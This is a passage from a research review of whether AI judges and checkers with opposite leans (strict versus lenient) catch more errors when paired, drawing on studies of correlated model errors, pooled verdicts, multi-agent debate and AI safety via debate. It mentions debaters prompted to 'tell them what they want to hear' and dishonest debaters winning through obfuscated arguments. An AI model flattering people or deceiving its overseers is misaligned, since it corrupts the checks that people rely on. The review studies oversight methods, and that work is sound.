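In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for effective votes, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters; Spiro's figure is about 1.3. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so no two of them could have cancelled each other's bias.

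The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models' judgement overlaps. Suppose an event had a 60 per cent chance of happening, two perfect forecasters said so, and it didn't happen. Both would have an error of +0.6, though neither made a mistake. Such luck raises the error on some questions and lowers it on others, so it is a poor explanation for the shared lean towards "yes". Because some models may have seen the outcomes in training, Spiro removed the 27 per cent of questions on which all three were extremely confident and correct, and the average correlation barely changed.

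Models that seem to have opposite tendencies can still make the same mistakes, as stock recommendations show. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock on the same day, they all recommended buying about 96 to 97 per cent of the time, even though 27.5 per cent of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", compared with 1.8 per cent of Claude's. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

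Zhang doesn't count "hold" as a call, and most of DeepSeek's "sells" came when at least one of the other models made no call. A "sell" from DeepSeek rarely coincided with a "buy" from another model. The figures cover only one market in one year, and a correlation close to 1 is almost inevitable when three models nearly always give the same answer.

The most direct evidence against pairing systems with opposite errors comes from Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 such questions. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low, −1.

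Each model answered each question about 350 times and mostly repeated its own error. For the typical model, 91 per cent of the variance in its errors came from differences between questions, and 9 per cent from differences between attempts at the same question. The models also made similar errors to one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged each model's error on each question, compared the models in pairs, and found a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with very large or very small answers inflated this figure, and it was between 0.64 and 0.67 with methods that limit their influence.

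Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million. In four of the five size ranges, all 15 models erred in the same direction on average. After removal of this shared trend, the models' errors still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. In the main experiment, all 15 models also overestimated on average across all questions, although for five of them the overestimation was too small to distinguish from zero. Averaging the 15 models therefore did not reduce the overall overestimation.

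If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, two models with an error correlation of 0.65 would err in opposite directions on about 27 per cent of questions, compared with half for independent models. Mixing models still helps a little because their errors only partly overlap. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6 per cent lower than the average for single-model teams, but it did no better than the best single-model team.

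Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off. None clearly tended to underestimate, so none could have offset a model that overestimates. Larger models that reason at length might make different errors, or at least smaller ones.

### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Some shared errors are weak evidence of how alike two AI systems are. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures, systems that work independently still fail together more often when some cases are harder than others.

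Kohli tested this explanation by sorting the sentence pairs into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them, then shuffling each judge's errors among the items within each group. This preserved each judge's error rate and any effect of the groups' difficulty, but removed any other source of correlation between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

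How hard a sentence is for people therefore explains little of the overlap in the systems' mistakes. But a sentence that almost everyone understands may still be hard for language models, and sorting sentences by how much people disagree about them wouldn't reveal that.

When both checkers miss the same flaw, bad work gets through whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If the flaw is hard to spot for any checker that sees the same evidence, the pair needs better evidence. If the two models share a misconception, a checker that learned differently might not have it.

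Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for the figures. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and they all appear to make the same mistake. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined MMLU, the exam Helm's questions come from. Of 5,984 questions that earlier researchers had rechecked, 6.25 per cent were flagged for a labelling error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks often inherit such errors unchanged and that some questions have no single best answer.

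A rough calculation shows how much errors in the answer keys could matter for Helm. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 20 per cent of questions and give the same answer on 60 per cent of those, or 12 per cent of all questions. In the worst case, 6.25 per cent of the answer keys are wrong and both models gave the right answer every time. Both models are then actually wrong on 13.75 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 5.75 per cent. Their agreement when both are wrong falls from 60 to 42 per cent. This is still above the 33 per cent expected by chance, but the excess over chance has shrunk by about two-thirds.

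Faulty answer keys distort measured error overlap more for accurate models, because they cause a larger share of those models' apparent errors. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and error overlap.

When every model misses a question, the question itself may be the problem. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that experts had reviewed. All 15 missed the same five. One of the five depended on a document the models didn't have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. Only the other two seem to show a weakness shared by the models, which tended to choose a specific option when the right answer was "both" or "none".

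Other evidence suggests that faulty answer keys are not the main cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of their Fermi questions as possibly having wrong answers, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5 per cent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.28 on simple statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two".

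### What multiple choice hides

Multiple-choice questions can make models look more alike than they are, because one tempting wrong option attracts every model that doesn't know the answer. On the Colombian questions, models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If they had written their own answers, they might have given many different wrong ones, and a person comparing the answers would have noticed the disagreement.

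However, multiple choice lowers the all-wrong rate, because when dozens of models choose from a short list, one of them is likely to pick the right option by luck. Chen tested 52 models on 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, and at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for free answers. Average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 per cent, and every model failed on 10 of the 79 questions, or 12.7 per cent. Five AI judges marked the free answers, so mistakes shared by the judges may have contributed to these results.

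A multiple-choice test may therefore exaggerate how often models share a particular wrong answer and hide how often they all fail. The Fermi estimates weren't multiple choice, so that format can't explain the overlap there.

### From benchmarks to checking work

Answering an exam question differs from checking someone else's answer, so two models that share gaps in knowledge might still notice different flaws in a document. There is less evidence about checking, but it also shows overlap in the mistakes models make.

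*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. One decision model made 92 errors on HealthBench, a test in which judges mark medical answers against written criteria. Three language models repeated these errors in 55.8 per cent of their judgements on the same cases, about twice the 27.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

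In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced code and analysis with planted errors, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 models then reviewed the work. The pooled findings of different reviewers included only 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, according to an automated comparison. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but a combined miss rate of more than 40 per cent is far above the rates at which all models were wrong on the mathematics and programming problems.

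Gorbett and colleagues come closest to the situation of two checkers passing the same bad work. They had pairs of open models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. The rate depends on each model's false-accept rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation r between their errors:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

At the default thresholds, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 30.2 per cent of the time on average, largely because the models accepted claims too readily. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that the models accepted fewer claims, the figure fell to 13.3 per cent. Of this, 9.3 percentage points came from the models' individual error rates and 4.0 from the correlation between their errors. At the stricter thresholds, the models would also have rejected more true claims.

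Choosing partners from different model families had a much smaller effect. The researchers tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared false accepts was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent instead of 9.8. With another type, the rate was slightly higher across families. On average, a second probe rejected only about two-fifths of the false claims that the more accurate probe had accepted. The share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent between pairs, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing which companies built the models.

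After the threshold adjustment, the models' written verdicts had an average error correlation of 0.25. Even a correlation this low can remove most of the benefit of pairing a strict checker with a lenient one. In the earlier example of 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, the strict checker passes 5 per cent of the bad outputs and fails 30 per cent of the good ones, while the lenient checker passes 30 per cent of the bad outputs and fails 5 per cent of the good ones. With error rates this far apart, the correlation can't exceed 0.35, and at that maximum the lenient checker passes every bad output that the strict one passes. The table assumes that the correlation is the same for good and bad outputs and that a person settles every disagreement correctly.

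| Error correlation | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs failed | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 1.5 | 13.5 | 320 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 36 | 270 |
| 0.35 (the maximum) | 5 | 45 | 250 |

In the bell-curve model, a single checker of the same ability could also send its 270 most doubtful outputs to a person by using two thresholds. It would then pass about 4.6 bad outputs and fail about 41 good ones. At a correlation of 0.25, adding a second model with the opposite tendency would therefore prevent fewer than six wrong verdicts per thousand outputs.

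## What happens when the verdicts of several AI judges are pooled

Several research teams have directly tested how pairs or panels of judges perform, rather than predicting it from error rates and correlations. They recorded each judge's verdicts separately, then tried different rules for combining them on the same work.

### When nearly every judge is lenient

In a study by Jain and colleagues, 14 AI models wrote comments to help high-school students fix mistakes in 366 of their Python programs. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts checked the 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 (7.6 per cent) wrong.

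Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the good comments but caught less than 25 per cent of the bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much stricter. It caught the most bad comments (53.5 per cent) and accepted the fewest good ones (83.8 per cent).

The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was good. The table shows each method's largest error, measured against the experts' figure. For the last two rows, it shows the average of the largest errors over repeated trials.

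| Method | Error in the estimated share of good comments |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 points (4.8 after repair of missing verdicts) |
| Veto by any four judges | 2.8 points |
| Correction for each judge's bias, no expert labels | 15.8 points |
| Correction for each judge's bias, five labelled sets | 1.2 points |

Majority voting did badly at first because 9.7 per cent of the verdicts were missing, mostly through formatting errors, and the rule counted each missing verdict as a vote against the comment. Even after repairs, the majority caught only 19.2 per cent of the bad comments. A vote among lenient judges gives a lenient result, so the rule for combining their verdicts has to be strict. A veto rule, which rejected any comment that at least four judges called invalid, caught 30.9 per cent of the bad comments and still accepted 95.5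 per cent of the good ones.

The veto's error in the table is small because its wrong verdicts nearly cancel out. Of 1,000 comments, about 925 would be good and 75 bad. At the veto's rates, it would reject 42 of the good ones and accept 52 of the bad ones. It would therefore accept 935 comments, which overstates the share of good ones by only one percentage point, even though 94 of its verdicts would be wrong. Accepting everything would produce only 75 wrong verdicts, but the veto is still the better choice if accepting a bad comment does at least 1.8 times as much harm as losing a good one.

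Moving one judge's threshold could also produce much of the veto's effect. In the bell-curve model, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would catch about 27 per cent of bad comments if its threshold were loosened until it accepted 95.5 per cent of good ones. The veto caught 31 per cent using 14 judges.

More than a quarter of the bad comments got past all 14 judges, so even rejecting every comment that any judge objected to would miss them. Doing so could also reject up to about 42 per cent of the good comments, since only about 58 per cent of them were accepted by all 14.

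### Correcting a judge instead of outvoting it

The most accurate method in the table estimates each judge's error rates and works backwards from them. If g is the share of comments that are good, the share that a judge passes is:

share passed = g × (share of good comments accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of bad comments accepted)

Suppose a judge accepts 97 per cent of good comments and 80 per cent of bad ones, and accepts 95.3 per cent of one model's comments. If g is the share of that model's comments that are good, then 0.97g + 0.80(1 − g) = 0.953, so g is 90 per cent. Each pairing of a judge with a comment-writing model gives one such equation, so 14 judges and 14 writers give 196 equations. These have 42 unknowns, because each writer has an unknown share of good comments and each judge has two unknown acceptance rates.

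Without expert labels, the calculation had an error of 15.8 points because its answers tended to reproduce the judges' own leniency. With labels for one model's comments, its error matched the veto's, and with labels for five models' comments, it fell to 1.2 points. The gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks, because the 1.2 points is an average over six trials, each with a different model held out, while the veto's 2.8 points is its worst result on six models.

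Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling five models' comments took 200 hours of human work. The veto needed labels too, because the researchers used them to find that a threshold of four objections worked best. The correction also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the comments. In the example above, if the judge's pass rate rose by one point for an unrelated reason, the estimate of g would rise by about six points.

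Correcting the overall share of bad comments doesn't identify which comments are bad. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to correct individual verdicts. An AI judge reads two answers and reports how confident it is that people would prefer the first. A second program takes that confidence and a numerical summary of the two answers, and learns from people's actual choices where the judge is over- or underconfident, for example when one answer is much longer than the other.

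Across five collections of human preferences, this correction raised the judge's accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. On the largest, with 73,900 comparisons, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent. Gains were generally larger with more labels to learn from. The method did at least as well as four other ways of correcting a single judge, but the researchers did not compare it with a panel. The second program receives a representation of the answers themselves, so it does more than adjust a threshold and acts partly as another checker that learned from different evidence.

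Rewriting the instructions can also change how readily a judge accepts answers, without adding a second model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models decide whether answers to difficult exam questions matched the correct answers. Wrongly accepted answers made up 81 per cent of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt, but 52 per cent with detailed instructions and examples, while accuracy barely changed. Nine of the ten models became stricter.

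### How many judges are worth adding

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested panels. They had the same ten models rate about 500 sentences on each of two measures, sentiment (how positive a sentence is) and toxicity, and compared the ratings with average human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaging the ratings of three judges that used different models reduced the average size of the bias by 37 per cent for sentiment and 35 per cent for toxicity. The prompts and rating scales could also differ within these panels. When only the model differed, the reductions were 28 and 19 per cent.

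Adding a second judge gave the largest gain, and judges beyond the third added little. This pattern is expected if judges' biases are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Averaging two judges would then shrink the typical bias by 29 per cent, three by 42 per cent and five by 55 per cent. The measured reductions for three judges are not far below 42 per cent, which suggests that some models' tendency to rate too high offset others' tendency to rate too low.

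This is good evidence that opposite leans can cancel, but the leans were small. For sentiment, a single judge's average bias was 0.07 points, while its typical error on an individual sentence was 0.37. For toxicity, the figures were 0.16 and 0.61. The panel results cover only average bias, so they don't show how much pooling improved the ratings of individual sentences. Changing the rating scale had a similar effect to adding judges. Single judges had an average bias of 0.08 points on scales of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, compared with 0.15 on the two coarser scales. One of the coarser scales worked especially badly for toxicity.

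Asking one model repeatedly improves accuracy much less than asking different models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) gave judges 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers and asked which was better. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with the majority of three and 48.2 per cent with the majority of five, a gain of about eight pairs over a single vote.

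Repeated verdicts from the Qwen3 models had an error correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, which makes five votes equivalent to at most 1.05 independent ones. For MiniMax models the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.4 independent ones. Juries of different models also did worse than Yang and colleagues would have expected if the models' errors were independent.

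Independence would not have helped the smallest judge, however. If a judge is right 46.3 per cent of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right only about 43 per cent of the time. Voting helps when most voters are right about a case and hurts when most are wrong. It therefore also hurts when a panel of lenient judges assesses bad work, because most of them will accept it.

Pooling verdicts from different models has produced mixed results. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested how well models rate debate speeches, pooling three weak judges improved the result by about 5 points, but pooling the strong judges had no effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge in its main comparison and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, though that judge was picked with hindsight,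 which favours it. By contrast, *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German law exams in which pooling three models improved agreement with the examiners by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

*GPBam* takes the median of three judges' marks, so that one unusually harsh or generous judge has limited influence. But if one judge always gives the lowest mark and another always gives the highest, the median is always the third judge's mark, and the other two do not affect the result.

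Shaik and colleagues took the majority vote of three judges, the lenient Claude Opus 4.6 and the stricter GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus almost never failed a claim that either of the other two passed. If GPT-5.4 or Gemini passes a claim, Opus almost always passes it too, which makes a majority, and if both fail it, Opus is outvoted. The panel therefore passes nearly the same claims as a rule that passes any claim accepted by GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The vote moderates Gemini's strictness, as the researchers intended, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini could do the same without Opus.

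### Choosing judges for their differences

If judges from different companies still share many errors, a designer might choose judges by how differently they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tests one way to do this. The method applies file compression to two models' responses to the same open-ended prompt. The better the responses compress together, the more structure they share. The researchers shuffle the text to estimate how much similarity comes from length and the mix of characters alone, then subtract that amount.

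The researchers formed every possible group of five from 38 models, selected the 200 most diverse groups and compared them with random groups of similar accuracy. When all five members of a group were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 4.0 percentage points less often in the diverse groups, after a correction for chance agreement. The 95 per cent interval ran from 9.2 points fewer to 1.1 points more, so it included zero. When the researchers also held similarity of meaning fixed, the difference was 1.7 points, and its interval again included zero.

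Majority voting gave a clearer result. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the matched groups. They also gave more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. The intervals for both differences excluded zero. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered. All the models were answering exam questions, so it remains untested whether choosing models the same way would help when they act as judges.

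In a test with actual judges, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models out of 32. Replacing at most two members with models that made different errors raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed models, which had mostly duplicated one another, ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, while their replacements ranked between fifteenth and last. The search used human labels to find these swaps, so a designer without labels could not repeat it.

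Li and colleagues also show that a panel can score higher on a measure of diversity even though its average verdict is less accurate. For example, one panel could consist of two identical pairs of judges, with no correlation between the pairs, and another of four judges whose errors all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The second panel scores 14 per cent higher on a standard measure of diversity, because no two members are identical. But the squared error of its average verdict is 25 per cent larger, and it has 1.6 effective votes, compared with 2 for the first panel.

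Changing the form of a single model's work can also make it err in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies specifications, which are exact logical statements of what a program should do. Software can check code against a specification, but the AI model that writes the specification may misread the task. In one task, the program must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of the 30 specifications one model wrote, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 as an answer for any list. Only five were correct, so choosing the most common version selects the mistake.

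One method cuts ten draft specifications into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them, designed so that the same statement has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The method accepts a specification only if a program can prove that it means the same as one in the other language.

| | Easier programming tasks | Harder programming tasks |
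|---|---|---|
| Two wrong specifications share the same error, one language | 25.2% | 10.1% |
| Two wrong specifications share the same error, two languages | 21.9% | 5.7% |
| Accepted specifications that are correct, most common version | 58% | 44% |
| Accepted specifications that are correct, two languages | 67% | 58% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, most common version | 73% | 49% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, two languages | 30% | 9% |

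Shared errors became rarer, but the method left most tasks without an accepted specification. This is partly a good thing, because the model's drafts included a correct specification for only 39 per cent of the easier tasks and 13 per cent of the harder ones. Choosing the most common version must therefore often have meant accepting a wrong one. Like any rule that requires two checks to agree, the method reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

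How the languages differed also mattered. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a separate half of the drafts and dropped the requirement for different structures, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15 per cent in relative terms. The benefit came from making it harder to repeat the same mistake. Neither version made the model stricter in one language and more lenient in the other.

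### When a different judge makes the panel worse

A weak judge can lower a panel's accuracy even if its errors are independent of the other judges' errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) reports that GPT-5-chat answered yes-or-no medical questions correctly 83.1 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 66.8 per cent and Llama-3.1-8b 66.0 per cent. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would be right 81.2 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-5-chat alone. The two weaker models would sometimes correct GPT-5-chat, but they would more often outvote it when it was right.

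For two equally accurate newcomers with independent errors to improve on a strong judge by majority vote, their agreement has to be more reliable than the strong judge's verdict. If the newcomers are each right with probability q and the strong judge with probability p, the condition is:

(q ÷ (1 − q))² > p ÷ (1 − p)

With p at 83.1 per cent, q must be above 69 per cent. Errors that the newcomers share would raise the bar further.

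Weighting the votes avoids this particular problem. Turkmen and colleagues looked up each pattern of verdicts in labelled data and chose the answer that was more often right when that pattern occurred. They also compared ways of choosing the panel. Picking the most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0 per cent with five members. Picking models whose answers overlapped least with the rest brought in Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-4.1-nano early, and the error rate levelled off at around 17.3 per cent. The best method combined each model's accuracy with how its errors depended on those of the models already chosen. It selected fairly strong models from different companies and reached an error rate of 16.3 per cent.

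GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on about 17 per cent of the questions, and even the best panel of five lowered that rate by less than one percentage point. Larger panels did worse, because 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns of verdicts and the researchers had only about 6,700 labelled questions from which to learn what each pattern meant.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. Their proof assumes that each model is wrong equally often on true and false statements. Strict and lenient checkers violate that assumption by definition, so the proof doesn't show whether they make good partners.

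Low overlap in errors does not by itself show that two judges make a good pair, because random errors also overlap very little. A checker that rejected 30 per cent of all work at random would look strict, and its errors would be independent of its partner's. If both had to accept a piece of work for it to pass, the random checker would block 30 per cent of the partner's false accepts, but it would also block 30 per cent of the good work the partner had accepted.

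### The missing comparison

None of these studies paired judges because they erred in opposite directions. A search found no study that did so and compared those pairs with both equally able pairs that err in the same direction and a single recalibrated judge, though this comparison would not be difficult to set up.

Researchers would measure each judge's false-accept and false-reject rates on labelled work, and then form pairs with opposite leans and pairs with the same lean. They would match the pairs on discrimination, the ability to tell good work from bad, instead of accuracy. Where 92 per cent of the work is good, as it was for the comments on student programs, a strict judge gets more verdicts wrong than a lenient one of equal ability. Matching on accuracy would therefore pair strict judges of high ability with lenient judges of lower ability.

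The single judge would get the same labelled examples as the pairs, to recalibrate its threshold, and the same amount of computing or human review. All three arrangements would then judge new work, including a kind that was not used in calibration. The unfamiliar kind matters because recalibration relies on the single judge's bias staying the same, while opposite biases in a pair may still offset each other if both grow.

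The analysis would need to treat good and bad work separately. A strict judge makes most of its errors on good work and a lenient one on bad work, so calculating their error correlation across all the work makes them look more independent than they are. If the earlier strict and lenient checkers, with error rates of 5 and 30 per cent, differ only in threshold, their error correlation is 0.35 within the good work alone or the bad work alone. Across all the work, it is only 0.13 if half the work is good.

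A small study could easily miss the effect. If the best arrangement prevented six more wrong verdicts per thousand cases than another, and the two differed on 3 per cent of cases, researchers would need about 6,500 labelled cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The data that Jain and colleagues released would allow a first test of opposite pairs, since they include all 14 judges' verdicts on comments that experts have marked. But they contain only 453 bad comments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to be the strict partner in every opposite pair. Any advantage of those pairs could therefore come from something other than that model's strictness, such as a better grasp of the students' code.

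## Experiments in which AI systems with opposed roles argue or review each other

The judges in the pooling studies never saw one another's reasoning. When AI systems see each other's reasoning, one that is wrong may learn why and change its answer, but one that is right may switch to its partner's wrong answer. Opposed roles therefore help only if the exchange corrects more errors than it introduces.

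### Agreeable and stubborn debaters

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran the experiment that comes closest to pairing models with opposite tendencies. Two or three language models answered a multiple-choice question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answered again over five rounds. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with its extended reasoning switched off. The questions came from MMLU Pro, a hard exam across many subjects, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. In some set-ups, another copy of Qwen acted as a judge, reading the exchange and picking one debater's answer.

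The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for pairs that had no instructions about temperament.

| Debaters | MMLU Pro, no judge | MMLU Pro, with judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwens | 66.6 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Two Llamas | 62.0 | 65.6 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| One of each | 65.8 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
| Better model alone | 66.5 | | 85.5 | |

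Without a judge, the pairs did no better than Qwen alone on MMLU Pro and worse on CommonsenseQA. Yao and colleagues found that when one debater started out right and the other wrong, the pairs failed to agree on the right answer in 55 to 63 per cent of cases on MMLU Pro and 80 to 86 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss would have failed only half the time, although some of the pairs' failures were stalemates in which one debater was still right. With a judge, the failure rate was 36 to 46 per cent.

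The researchers then used prompts to set how agreeable each debater was, on a scale from 1 to 8. They told a level 1 debater, the "troublemaker", to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing. They told a level 8 debater, the "peacemaker", to "tell them what they want to hear", even if that meant sacrificing some accuracy. They tried every combination of levels, 45 for two copies of one model and 81 for two different models.

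Pairs of two very agreeable debaters usually did worst, but no single combination of temperaments was always best. On CommonsenseQA, the mixed pair did best with two troublemakers, at 82.1 per cent, while a trio of one Llama and two Qwens did best with a peacemaker among troublemakers. Two Qwens scored 83.9 per cent with their best combination and 83.6 per cent without any temperament prompt, a difference of about three questions out of 1,221. Even at their best, both pairs scored below Qwen alone. Temperament mattered more on MMLU Pro, where the mixed pair's best combination beat its worst by 5.9 points.

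Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. But they picked the best of dozens of combinations based on scores from the same questions they used to compare them, so luck accounts for part of any small lead. The results support avoiding two peacemakers more strongly than they support pairing opposites.

### How far a temperament stands in for a real difference in error

The agreeableness scale sets how readily a model agrees with its partner, not how much evidence it requires before accepting an answer. A peacemaker agrees whether or not its partner is right. If it disagrees with a troublemaker, it will tend to adopt the troublemaker's answer, so the pair's answers end up roughly the same as the troublemaker's would have been alone.

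The two ends of the scale don't produce opposite errors either. At level 8 the model may sacrifice accuracy, so some of its mistakes come from following the prompt rather than from misjudgement. At level 1 it is asked to judge honestly and independently, which any checker should do and which is not the same as being strict.

Temperament also does not help when both debaters start with the same wrong answer, because they have nothing to disagree about. In debates between two copies of one model on MMLU Pro, about 10 per cent of all questions began with only one debater right and ended without agreement on the right answer. Given the failure rates above, only about one question in six can have begun with only one debater right.

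Using different models gives debaters more to disagree about, but the results are mixed. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that earlier studies most consistently attribute gains from debate to differences between models. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, cautions that such gains may come from including a more capable model. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups only occasionally beat the best group built from a single model.

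*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested mixed teams of ten small agents, five from each of two models, and found them worse than the better single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic problems, a team of Qwens and Llamas scored 33.7 per cent after debate, compared with 58.8 per cent for Qwens alone. A team of Llamas and Ministrals scored 62.0 per cent on the same problems, compared with 39.3 and 20.7 per cent for the two models in separate teams. A mixed team can therefore do much better or much worse than the better single-model team, and knowing which models were in it was not enough to predict the result.

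Discussion can also reduce the differences that a designer built into the systems. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five models from different families produced better creative work by debating than by voting, but debate made the results of separate sessions more alike.

### The argument for debate with assigned sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a more formal contest in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker model, decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system rewarded for winning has a reason to argue for the truth.

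Debate can reduce a large question to one small enough for a judge to check. Suppose a debater says that a company's revenue was 50 million dollars, based on 10,000 invoices, which are too many for the judge to read. The debater has to split the total into ten parts, and the opponent names the part it disputes. The debater then splits that part into ten, and so on. After four rounds, only one invoice is in dispute, and the judge can read it.

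If the total is wrong, at least one part is wrong at every step, so an honest opponent can always point to an error. If the total is right and the figures are honest, a dishonest opponent ends up disputing an invoice that turns out to be correct. In Krishna and Morgan's model, rebuttal also lets one adviser expose another, but the decision maker cannot check anything.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes the toy experiment that accompanied the proposal. Two AI systems saw a picture of a digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, the judge, which saw nothing else. The judge identified the digit 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when it saw random pixels.

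Real arguments don't always split so neatly. A dishonest debater may build an argument that is persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate, a problem called obfuscated arguments. Theorists have since tried to design rules that let an honest debater win with modest computing power, even against an opponent with vastly more.

### Opposite sides, shared blind spots

The proposal gives the debaters opposed goals but not opposite error tendencies, and two copies of one model share the same blind spots. In the revenue example, suppose one invoice is for a refundable deposit and both copies wrongly treat deposits as revenue. The copy assigned to attack the total will look for a fault, but it has no reason to choose that invoice. It will probably dispute a correctly counted invoice and lose, which will make the judge more confident in the wrong total.

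Telling a copy to look for errors may still help it catch an oversight, but not an error that it takes for the truth.

Most debate experiments cannot measure how much harm shared blind spots do, because the researchers know the right answer and assign one debater to argue for it. In practice, every proposed answer may be wrong. Chen's study, for example, included mathematics problems that no model solved. If two of the models' answers to one of those problems had been debated, both debaters would have been defending a wrong answer.

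### What to compare debate with

Early experiments with language models were discouraging. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 study in which people who read AI-written arguments for different answers to a hard test did no better than people who didn't.

Two experiments in 2024 were more encouraging. Akbir Khan and colleagues at Anthropic let debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. With debaters trained to be persuasive, AI judges answered 76 per cent of questions about the story correctly, compared with 54 per cent without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, science and questions about images. They also found that debate helped judges more than a single adviser did. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered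 the question alone.

Part of the gain in Khan's experiment came from the debaters' ability to quote a text that the judge could not see. A pair of checkers that see the same file as the judge does not have this advantage.

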